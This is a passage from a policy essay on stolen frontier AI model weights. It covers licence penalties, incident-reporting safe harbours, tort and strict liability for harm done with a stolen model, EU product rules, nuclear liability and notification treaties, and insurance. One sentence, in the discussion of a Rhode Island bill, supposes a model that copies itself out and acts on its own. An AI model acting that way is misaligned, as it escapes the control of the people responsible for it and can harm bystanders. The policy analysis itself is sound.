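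The nuclear exemption also relies on the armed forces to deal with what the company doesn't. Weights have no comparable protector, so a similar exemption would leave nobody responsible for stopping OC5 attacks. Intelligence agencies could share warnings with developers, vet key staff and test the defences, and the licensing body could raise the design basis threat as that help arrived. If a model would be intolerably dangerous in the hands of a top-tier state and nobody can protect it from one, the licensing body should refuse the licence to train it rather than rely on fining the developer after a theft.

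#### Settling who did it

If the penalty depended on whether a state stole the weights, every robbed developer would want to blame a state, but few could prove it, because governments hire criminals and criminals can imitate government hackers. A developer is badly placed to judge who robbed it, as OpenAI was when it was hacked in 2023. Sixty years later, people still dispute whether Israel took the uranium that went missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

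The AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require developers to name any known or suspected attacker in their reports. The Secretary of Commerce could pass the name on to intelligence agencies, which are better able to check it. The agencies could take as long as they needed, since a government may want to know the culprit years later for diplomacy or sanctions.

A regulator can decide whether to penalise the developer without knowing who stole the weights. An outside tester could rebuild the part of the system that the thief got through, once as it was and once as the plan required, and repeat the attack on both. If the attack works on both, the plan was too weak and the developer is not to blame for the theft. If it works only on the system as it was, the developer's failure to follow the plan let the thief in.

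Sometimes the records will be too poor for anyone to repeat the attack. The licensing body can then penalise the developer for missing records, if the plan required them, and leave the rest unresolved. It shouldn't assume that a developer with bad records also caused the theft, but the penalty must be large enough that nobody gains by deleting records.

### SolarWinds and Uber

In 2020, attackers whom most observers identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds. The code potentially gave them access to thousands of SolarWinds customers. The company told investors about the attack that December, soon after discovering it. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, note that the SEC had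 never before brought a cybersecurity case against anyone in that job.

The SEC accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security, not of being hacked. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The SEC had called the company's first announcement incomplete, but the judge found that this criticism relied on hindsight and that investigators were still working out what had happened at the time. The SEC also argued that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls, but the judge held that the law concerned financial transactions. The judge also found that two misclassified incidents did not show that the company's system for disclosing problems was deficient.

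The surviving claim concerned the Security Statement, a page on SolarWinds' website that described the company's password and access rules. The judge allowed the SEC to try to prove that SolarWinds hadn't followed them. By April 2025 the SEC had conceded that the company did enforce password complexity, assign access by role and test its software for flaws. The SEC dropped the case for good that November. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

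The claim that survived is the most useful one for a licence, because it depended on whether the company had done what it said it did. That is close to asking whether a developer followed its security plan. The SEC spent two years on that question without success, partly because it based its case on a web page. An approved plan with regular inspections would make the answer much easier to find. The judge's tolerance of an incomplete first announcement is also worth copying, since a developer that must give warning within a day shouldn't be penalised for leaving out what it didn't yet know.

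The case is weak evidence of how courts will treat other robbed companies. Tannenbaum and Rudawski point out that the facts turned out better for SolarWinds than the SEC had alleged, and that another court might have ruled differently. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that the case also made industry leaders fear that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses if regulators could later use the documents against them. Developers need those documents because other staff can't fix a weakness until someone has recorded it.

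American courts have been harsher about concealment. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and of concealing a crime. The charges concerned what he did after his team detected the breach. The security vendor Cyberwerksuite reports that he received three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, and that the judge warned future defendants to expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

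A personal penalty can deter an executive from hiding a theft where a corporate fine doesn't. Hiding the theft saves the company $200 million, and the shareholders pay any fine years later, perhaps after the executive has left. A licence could require a named executive to sign each report and to certify every quarter that the company has reported every reportable theft, with criminal liability, including possible prison, for knowingly false statements. If executives were also liable for honest mistakes, they would arrange to know as little as possible.

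### Protecting the report

Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report reduces this unfairness, but a developer may still fear that its report will become the main evidence against it. A safe harbour limits how others can use the report.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has a strong one. Nobody could use a report, or anything the developer wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. There are three exceptions:

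- Agencies can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The Secretary can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself, for example against a false or late report.
- The developer remains liable for the underlying conduct if somebody can prove it with information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose a developer reports that an intruder copied its weights while logging on the weight store was switched off, which breached the developer's security plan. The licensing body could use the report to warn other companies, and could probably order the developer to turn logging back on, since that reduces a risk. It could not fine the developer on the basis of the report.

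The bill leaves unclear whether the regulator could send an inspector to look at the logs and fine the developer for what the inspector found. The evidence would come from the developer's computers, but the inspector would have known where to look only because of the report. If that evidence counts as independent, the safe harbour protects very little, but if it doesn't, a developer could make every embarrassing fact unusable by including it in the report.

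The ban on using reports "to regulate" the developer would be a particular problem for a licence, because the licensing body has to be able to change a security plan that has just failed. It would be better to let the licensing body use the report freely to change the plan, suspend training or order repairs, and to restrict only punishment. The developer could receive immunity from fines for breaches that it disclosed fully and on time, except for deliberate ones and those that an inspector had already told it to fix. Everyone would then be free to examine the logs, and nobody would need to argue about where the idea came from. (Whether injured people can use the report in court is a separate question.)

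American defence contractors have a more modest protection. Under *204.7302 Policy*, part of the Defense Department's purchasing rules, a cyber incident that a contractor reports is not "by itself" evidence of inadequate security. The official in charge of the contract must consult the department's cybersecurity staff and consider the incident as part of an overall assessment of whether the contractor complied.

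A licence should never treat a theft by itself as proof of poor security, because that inference is often wrong when OC5 attackers are active. This rule works in defence because the department has other evidence. Contractors that must meet its security standard need an assessment no more than three years old when they win a contract, and government staff carry out the most thorough assessments. A licensing body that never inspected developers would have only the theft as evidence.

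The FRONTIER Act appears to offer neither protection. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports, and those who did could sue for violations, including a large developer's failure to follow its own security framework. A developer that reported a theft within 72 hours might therefore be sending evidence to dozens of officials with the power to fine it.

Developers also need protection when they warn each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies and agencies share information about threats without worrying about liability or competition law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress extended it in February, but only until the end of September 2026. A licensing law should include its own version, so that developers are still protected if Congress doesn't renew the Act.

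### Graduated consequences

With those protections in place, penalties could rise with the developer's conduct:

| What the developer did | Fine | Effect on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the plan and reported on time | None | The licensing body strengthens the plan |
| Broke the plan in a way that didn't help the thief, and reported on time | None if it fixes the fault by a deadline | More frequent inspections |
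| Broke the plan in a way that let the thief in, and reported on time | None, or a small one | No new large training run until an outside tester approves the repairs |
| Broke the plan deliberately, or ignored an order to fix it | Several times what it saved | Limit on the size of training runs, with an outside monitor on site |
| Hid the theft | Well above the cost of reporting | Possible revocation, and prosecution of the people responsible |

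Large fines after a theft are a poor way to make developers follow their plans, though the low fines for developers that report a theft might outrage the victims of a stolen model. Suppose a developer saves $60 million over two years by skipping a security measure. If it has a 5 per cent chance of a theft each year, and the authorities learn of only 20 per cent of thefts, the chance that it ever pays a fine is about 2 per cent. The fine would have to exceed $3 billion to outweigh the saving. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the missing measure during those two years, a $120 million fine for skipping it would be enough, even if no theft occurred.

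So inspections should be the main way of enforcing security plans. The licensing body could then be lenient with a developer that reports a theft, because a developer that had been skipping security measures would probably have been penalised already.

The developer must also be able to pay the fine. Laube and Böhme note that an unlimited fine makes the problem trivial, and they cap the fine in their model at a level they assume a regulator could collect. A developer with $500 million in revenue can't pay $800 million, so threatening it with $5 billion adds no deterrence. The threat of revocation can, since a licence may be worth far more than the company has in the bank. If the licence is worth $10 billion to the developer and a concealed theft leads to revocation one time in ten, the threat is equivalent to a fine of about $1 billion.

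This works only if the threat is credible. Revoking a leading developer's licence would help its foreign rivals and cut off its customers, so a licensing body with no other penalty would probably do nothing. The table includes intermediate steps so that the body doesn't have to choose between revoking the licence and doing nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act also has graduated steps, but for dangerous models rather than careless companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, they range from slowing a model down, through limiting access and suspending operations, to a complete shutdown, and other violations of the Act carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

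Training without a licence must also be expensive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that worked on a frontier model without the required registration would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The bill is much tougher on anyone who disobeys an emergency order. Besides the fine of up to $10 million a day, a wilful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Training after a licence is revoked should be punished similarly.

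Revoking a developer's licence, the harshest penalty under the licence, could lead to another theft, because the developer still has its weights and may soon have fewer security staff to guard them. The revocation order should therefore require the developer to keep protecting the weights, move them offline, or transfer them to somebody the licensing body trusts.

### Measures against the thief

Penalising a developer does not make stealing less attractive to a foreign government. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, is aimed at the people who take models. The Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American companies, and which government agencies in countries such as China and Russia had helped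 them. The Secretary of Commerce would report the findings to Congress a month later and update them each year for three years. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

Despite its title, the bill may not cover an ordinary theft of weights. It defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, and the rest of the definition is written for attackers who query the model, as in distillation. Someone who breaks into a storage server and copies the weights doesn't query the model, and may want to run it rather than train a new one. Adding the unauthorised copying of weights to the definition would fix this.

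The bill would also let victims choose whether to take part in the government's consultation. A licence could supply better evidence, because the investigation reports would already describe the thief's methods and servers. The rules on using these reports would need to distinguish between the developer and the thief. The AI Incident Reporting Act's safe harbour bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that wrote it, but its wording doesn't bar using the report against the thief.

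Naming the culprits probably won't stop a determined intelligence agency, but it could make it harder for a company to sell a service built on stolen weights, since foreign customers and cloud providers would know the weights were stolen. Developers might also be slightly more willing to report a theft if they expected the thief to be pursued. A fine on developers meant to encourage reporting could also discourage it.

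## Who pays if a stolen model causes harm

A fine goes to the government, so it does not compensate people injured by an attacker using a stolen model. They would have to sue. But the thief may work for a foreign state, and the attacker may never be found, which would leave the developer as the only defendant who can be located and can pay damages.

Suppose that eight months after the theft in the running example, a criminal group obtains the model and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software. The group shuts down the hospital's systems and demands a ransom. A patient in intensive care suffers brain damage when the monitors fail, and she sues the model's developer in an American state court. No court seems to have decided a case like hers.

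Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that such a claim belongs to negligence law. The stricter law on defective products would not apply, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. To win, the patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates her kind of loss.

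### A duty to strangers

American law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but courts hesitate to impose liability when someone else's crime causes the harm. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, covers this problem. According to the summary in *AI Liability* (2024), most American courts hold people liable for carelessly and foreseeably enabling others to do harm, though the law varies by state.

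The most useful precedent on duty of care is a lawsuit over anthrax. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax spores that somebody had sent in letters. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the spores came from one of their laboratories and that samples had been going missing from the army's laboratory since 1992. The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger killed by an unknown criminal.

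The Supreme Court of Florida rejected that argument by four votes to one in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008). It held that a laboratory handling such material owes the general public a duty to take reasonable care to stop outsiders from getting and spreading it. The court reasoned that the duty grows with the risk, and that victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose.

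The injured patient could make both points about a stolen model. The developer would answer that anthrax is dangerous by nature, whereas its model mostly writes emails and computer code. But if its own safety tests had shown that the model could find serious flaws in common software once its refusals were removed, the developer could hardly call the hospital attack unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating such dangers, which is a good reason for a licence to require the tests.

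Other states don't have to follow Florida. Ramakrishnan cites a 2013 North Carolina decision that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not create "automatic liability" when someone takes it and commits a crime. But the patient's claim doesn't depend on automatic liability, because she is alleging carelessness.

### What counts as careless

A common test for breach, which American judges have used since the 1940s, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a security measure costs $30 million a year and would reduce the annual chance of a theft from 5 to 3 per cent. If a theft would do $5 billion of harm on average, the measure prevents $100 million of expected harm a year (0.02 × $5 billion), and skipping it looks negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation, and the patient would more likely rely on a simpler fact, such as a missing log or an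 unpatched server.

If the developer had broken its approved security plan, that would greatly help a victim suing over harm from the stolen model. Following the plan would help the developer's defense, although in most states compliance with a regulation doesn't settle whether a company was careful.

A person who sues over harm caused by a stolen model may have trouble getting evidence, because the safe harbour in the AI Incident Reporting Act would keep the developer's incident report out of court. This is tolerable if the plaintiff can get the underlying logs. A licensing law should explicitly give plaintiffs access to those logs and to the licensing body's finding on whether a theft occurred.

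Negligence has a more basic limitation. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, makes this observation and expects courts to treat AI companies similarly. A court might examine the developer's passwords and network limits without asking whether the developer should have trained a model it couldn't protect from a foreign intelligence service. If the developer used the best security available and lost the weights anyway, the patient would probably get nothing.

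### Three facts about the attack

To show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, the patient would have to prove that:

- the attackers used the stolen model
- they could not have carried out the attack with another model or without one
- reasonable security would have prevented the theft

Suppose the evidence makes these three points 80, 70 and 80 per cent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 per cent. The standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not", so the patient wins if the jury applies it to each point separately and loses if the jury applies it to all three together.

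The first point may be the hardest to prove. The hospital's investigators will find malicious code and traces of the break-in, but probably not the model that planned it. The fingerprinting methods described earlier need the suspect model's weights or answers. If the criminals had used the developer's paid service, its records might have settled the question. Even a developer with good records can be slow to recognise its own model's work. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

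The second point gets harder to prove as time passes. If the attack happens after a similarly capable model has become free to download, the developer can argue that the criminals would have used that one instead.

Weil thinks problems of proof like these will defeat many claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because courts often relax the rules on causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. California's courts went further for women harmed by the drug DES. The women could not show which company had made the pills they were harmed by, so the courts let them recover from several manufacturers according to market share.

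The 1998 rule could help the patient with the third point, since careless storage makes theft more likely and a theft followed. It helps less with the other two points. The DES approach would suit a case where several developers had carelessly lost similar models, but not one where the alternative was a model its maker had lawfully published.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Even if the patient proves all three facts, the developer can argue that the criminals' deliberate act was a "superseding cause", an event so unexpected that it ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. The leading case on stolen dangerous goods is the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978).

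On December 7, 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine outside Anchorage, damaging buildings within two miles and some beyond. Four men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the same site a day or two earlier. The companies that ran the magazine argued that the thieves had caused the damage.

The court held the companies liable without asking whether they had been careless. It would have excused them only if the thieves' act had been "highly extraordinary", and thieves burning premises to hide a theft did not meet that test. The companies also knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before.

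A developer with a history of break-ins would be in a similar position. Even without that history, a developer whose security plan named state-backed thieves as the main threat would struggle to call theft extraordinary. Under the general American rule, which Ramakrishnan also cites, a crime does not end a defendant's liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

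But the explosives went off where the companies had stored them, and the court relied on this, noting that this was exactly the danger created by storing them there. The stolen model did its damage months later, in a hospital with no connection to the developer, and may have passed through several hands. American courts have long disagreed about a similar case, in which a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief runs somebody over. Many have refused to hold the driver liable.

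The anthrax case would have been a closer guide, since someone took the spores from a laboratory and used them elsewhere. But the Florida court decided only that a duty existed and left causation for trial. After eight years in court, the government settled before trial for $2.5 million and denied negligence, according to PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*.

The chain of causation from the developer to the harm would probably hold if ordinary precautions would have stopped the theft and, within a year or two, the attackers used the model for something the developer had tested for and considered dangerous. It would be much weaker if a foreign agency had stolen the model by an unprecedented method, kept it for years and then lost it to a criminal.

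### Damages and an empty bank account

The patient can claim for medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. Others harmed by the attack may get less. A nearby pharmacy that lost a week's business because the hospital closed has suffered a purely financial loss, which American courts usually don't compensate in negligence cases. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft legal principles, also concentrates on bodily injury and property damage. A developer that expects to pay only for injury and property damage will underestimate the harm a stolen model could do.

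A large attack could also cost more than the developer owns. If a developer worth $10 billion is liable for $50 billion of harm, the victims get at most a fifth of what they are owed, and the developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $40 billion.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the patient would still have to show that the attackers used the stolen model and could not have carried out the attack without it. She would not have to prove carelessness or show that better security would have prevented the theft.

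Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the older of two tests still in use, they weigh how likely and severe the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, and whether the activity is common, suits its location and benefits the community. Some of these factors favor strict liability for storing the weights of a very capable model, since few companies do it and RAND doubted that anyone could yet stop the best-resourced states from stealing them. But the location hardly matters, and the benefits to the community are large. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things and not to those who supply them.

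Weil has made the fullest case for strict liability in AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developers to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Market pressure does not protect the hospital patient, who was never a customer and so cannot take her business elsewhere. Like a fine for every theft, strict liability would encourage precautions that no regulator has thought of, and it would not require prior agreement on how dangerous AI is. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to a proposal by Ramakrishnan and others to use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

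Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers are never paid for many of AI's benefits, so if they must pay for all the harm, they will withhold useful abilities. For example, a model that teaches programming very well will occasionally teach a thief, and a developer that had to pay for every resulting theft might make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Weil would subsidize the benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough.

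This objection is convincing for models that a developer offers to the public, but less so for stolen ones. A rule limited to theft would make storing dangerous weights more expensive without raising the cost of answering customers' questions. It might still discourage developers from lending copies to outside testers, since those copies could also be stolen.

The risk of insolvency is a better argument against strict liability. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could halve its annual chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, from 2 to 1 per cent, by spending $150 million on extra security. The security would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so under strict liability the security saves it only 1 per cent of that, or $100 million, and it won't buy it. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, so the same security saves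 it 2 per cent of $10 billion, or $200 million, and is worth buying. This assumes that courts can tell whether the developer was careful. Because a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, strict liability works best with compulsory insurance, which Weil also proposes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his plan to make the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and to use punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

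### Bills that mostly overlook theft

Theft was already part of this debate in 2023. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, suggested that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of exfiltrated models, or else a specific duty on developers. Most later bills don't mention theft, and their effect on the patient's claim varies:

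- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which the hospital attack might be.
- The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make developers liable however careful they were, but not if the user intended the harmful conduct. The hospital's attackers did, so it would not help the patient. It could help somebody whom a model injured after copying itself out and acting on its own.
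- A New York bill would impose strict liability for injuries to people who were not using the model. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists it as in committee since January 2026.
- An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over very large harms unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published safety reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If the attack was large enough for the bill to apply, victims of a merely careless developer would get nothing.

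Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that publishes its model weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years. Neither limit appears in the general rule, which would seem to cover a developer whose weights were stolen. That developer could therefore owe more than one that published the same model. Adding a clause that applies the same limits to theft would fix this.

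### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover most of today's models.

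Under Article 13, if a defect and somebody else's act together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. A European patient could therefore recover from a developer even though criminals had carried out the attack, but she would have to show that the model was defective.

It will be difficult to show that the stolen model was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including cybersecurity. But the thief got in through a weakness in the developer's storage, not in the model, and may have removed the model's refusals. A court could perhaps treat the servers and the model as one system, but that would stretch the directive.

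The EU's Product Liability Directive is least likely to cover models that a developer considered too dangerous to release. Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a thief who does either is not acting on the developer's behalf. A developer that used the model for its own business inside the EU might have put it into service, but most frontier developers do their research elsewhere. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, so victims would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

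### What the nuclear treaties do

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where one accident could injure thousands of people and bankrupt the company responsible. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear site is liable whether or not it was careless, and the victims cannot sue anyone else. This includes damage from material that somebody stole from the site. A licence could impose similar rules for model weights, with some changes:

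| | Vienna Convention | Possible rule for stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator alone | The developer, which could recover the money from a careless cloud company |
| Cap | Each state can set one, originally no lower than $5 million; a 1997 protocol raised the minimum to roughly $400 million | Several billion dollars, with no cap if the developer broke its plan deliberately |
| Insurance | Compulsory up to the cap, and the state pays if it falls short | The same |
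| Time limit | 10 years from the incident, and no more than 20 years from a theft | Harm that occurs before equally capable models are free to download |
| War | No liability for damage due to armed conflict or civil war | No liability for use in a war, but full liability after peacetime espionage |

Because stolen weights lose their importance much faster than plutonium, a limit shorter than 20 years would cost victims little and make the risk much easier to insure. (The 1997 protocol allows 30 years from the incident for death and injury.)

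The war exclusion would matter less than it seems, since a developer would still be liable if a foreign intelligence service stole its model weights in peacetime. Compensation does not imply blame, so a developer that had followed its plan would owe it even though the same licence would not fine that developer. As the Alaskan court reasoned about explosives, the loss should fall on the business that created the risk for its own benefit, not on the bystanders it harmed.

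Nuclear law offers less help in proving which model the attackers used, because radiation can often be traced to its source, but malicious code usually can't be traced to the model that wrote it. The American system suggests how victims could be compensated without that proof. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute to a common pool of roughly $16 billion. If 15 licensed developers each promised $500 million, victims could draw on $7.5 billion. A victim would then have to show that the attackers used a model stolen from a licensee, but not which licensee. Careful developers would partly pay for careless ones, so each developer's contribution should depend on how well it does in inspections.

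### Insurance that excludes spies

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The American government later blamed the Russian military, and Merck's property insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action".

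Merck sued, and a New Jersey court ruled in its favour. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required a connection to military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a company outside any war. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Copying a developer's weights would not normally do that, so the theft itself might still be insured. The exclusion is more likely to apply if the stolen model is later used to attack hospitals or power stations, when victims would need the money.

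An exclusion that depends on who the attacker was invites long disputes, because the insurer would want to blame a foreign state and the developer would want to blame ordinary criminals. Victims would have to wait for the outcome. A licence should therefore require a policy that pays victims first and lets the insurer and the government settle afterwards which of them bears the cost.

The insurance also needs to cover claims made years after the theft. Companies' liability insurance often covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so a developer whose weights were stolen in 2027 might have no cover for an attack that used them in 2029 if it had changed insurers or closed. The licence could require cover that lasts as long as the liability, even after the developer gives up its licence.

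Insurers may well refuse to cover theft by the most capable states at any affordable price, because they have no record of past losses on which to base premiums and one stolen model could lead to many claims at once. The government could cover that risk for a fee, as it covers part of the risk of terrorism. If the fee depended on how dangerous the model was and how well the developer protected it, a developer would know before training a very dangerous model what the fee for keeping it would be.

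## Telling other states and an international body

The attack on the hospital could happen in any country, because a stolen model works equally well anywhere. If the developer is American and the hospital is in Portugal, the Portuguese government may learn of the theft only after the monitors fail. No treaty in force appears to oblige the United States to warn Portugal.

A government facing a sudden rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks would want to know if a powerful model had been stolen. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which the British prime minister told MPs about such a rise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of these attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though nobody has publicly linked them to stolen weights.

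### What a foreign government could do

A foreign government could harden its hospitals and power grids, but it couldn't test their defenses against the stolen model without a copy. It would have to depend on the developer's search for software flaws, suggested earlier. The developer's home government could tell the foreign government which programs would need urgent fixes and when to expect them, so that hospitals had staff ready to install them.

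It could also ask cloud companies to look for the model on rented computers, but the model would be hard to find. The one-terabyte file in the running example would fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips (8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes), so the thief may need only one machine among many thousands. A cloud company could compare hashes of its customers' files with the stolen file's hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. More robust fingerprints require reading customers' weights, which honest customers would resent.

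Details about the thief are probably more useful to a cloud company than details about the model. For example, the thief may have used the same card to pay for the first server and others. The country that hosts the first server should be told as soon as the developer sends its early warning, before the hosting company deletes its records. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, a member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

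A government with frontier developers of its own has the most to gain from a warning. It can check whether the same break-in would work on them and whether one of them has the stolen model, since a licensing body could demand access to its own licensee's weights. Zhang and Goldstein's test needs only each model's table of word representations, so the models could be compared without either government seeing the other developer's full model. Each side could send its table to a neutral laboratory, which would report whether the tables matched.

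### The Chernobyl treaty

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days. It made an announcement only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which works as follows:

1. The duty begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety.
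2. The state where it happened must "forthwith" notify the states that may be physically affected and the IAEA. It gives the nature, time and place of the accident.
3. The IAEA immediately passes the notice on to all its members, the other parties and anyone else who may be affected.
4. The state promptly sends whatever it knows that could help others limit the harm, such as the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and its own protective measures.
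5. It adds updates until the emergency ends, and answers affected states' questions as far as is practicable.

Each country must have a contact point available at all times. These stages closely resemble those suggested earlier for a developer's reports, and the treaty likewise doesn't require proof of harm before a report is made.

The contents of the notice are also worth copying. A state must describe the cause of the accident only as far as it bears on the release across borders, so its neighbours learn what is coming without necessarily learning everything that was wrong with the plant. After a theft of weights, a state would likewise describe what the model can do and what hardware it needs, but not how the thief got in.

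But a weather forecast can show which countries fallout will reach, and no similar forecast exists for where a stolen file will go. Other countries also have no instruments that would detect a theft of weights, as Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. The treaty probably works partly because governments expect their neighbours to discover a large leak, so the same wording would give them less reason to report stolen weights.

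### Stolen nuclear material

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other states "as soon as possible" of a theft of nuclear material or a credible threat of one. The state decides which others "appear to it to be concerned", and it also informs the IAEA where appropriate. States must help to recover the material if asked. A state that receives information in confidence may pass it on only with the sender's consent.

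Two of the convention's exceptions would cause problems in a treaty on weights. The convention doesn't cover material for military purposes, but an army and a law firm might use the same AI model. It also lets a state withhold anything that its own law forbids it to share or that would jeopardise its security. A government could say that about almost any theft by a foreign intelligence service. A treaty on weights could let governments withhold the details on these grounds, but not the fact that somebody may have stolen a model with certain dangerous abilities.

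The convention also requires its members to punish certain offences, including theft of nuclear material and some unauthorised possession of it. A similar rule should cover model weights, because otherwise police in the country where a stolen model turns up might have no legal ground to seize it.

### The trafficking database

In 1995 the IAEA set up the Incident and Trafficking Database, through which governments tell each other about nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that the database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of older incidents.

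The other 111 states may have had nothing to report in 2025, or may have had incidents and not reported them. The figures don't show which, because joining creates no obligation to report. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but say this is "rarely accomplished in practice". They also say the database isn't designed as an alert system. The IAEA runs a separate website for emergencies. Sometimes a country's contact point doesn't know about a case because the police have told only the prosecutors.

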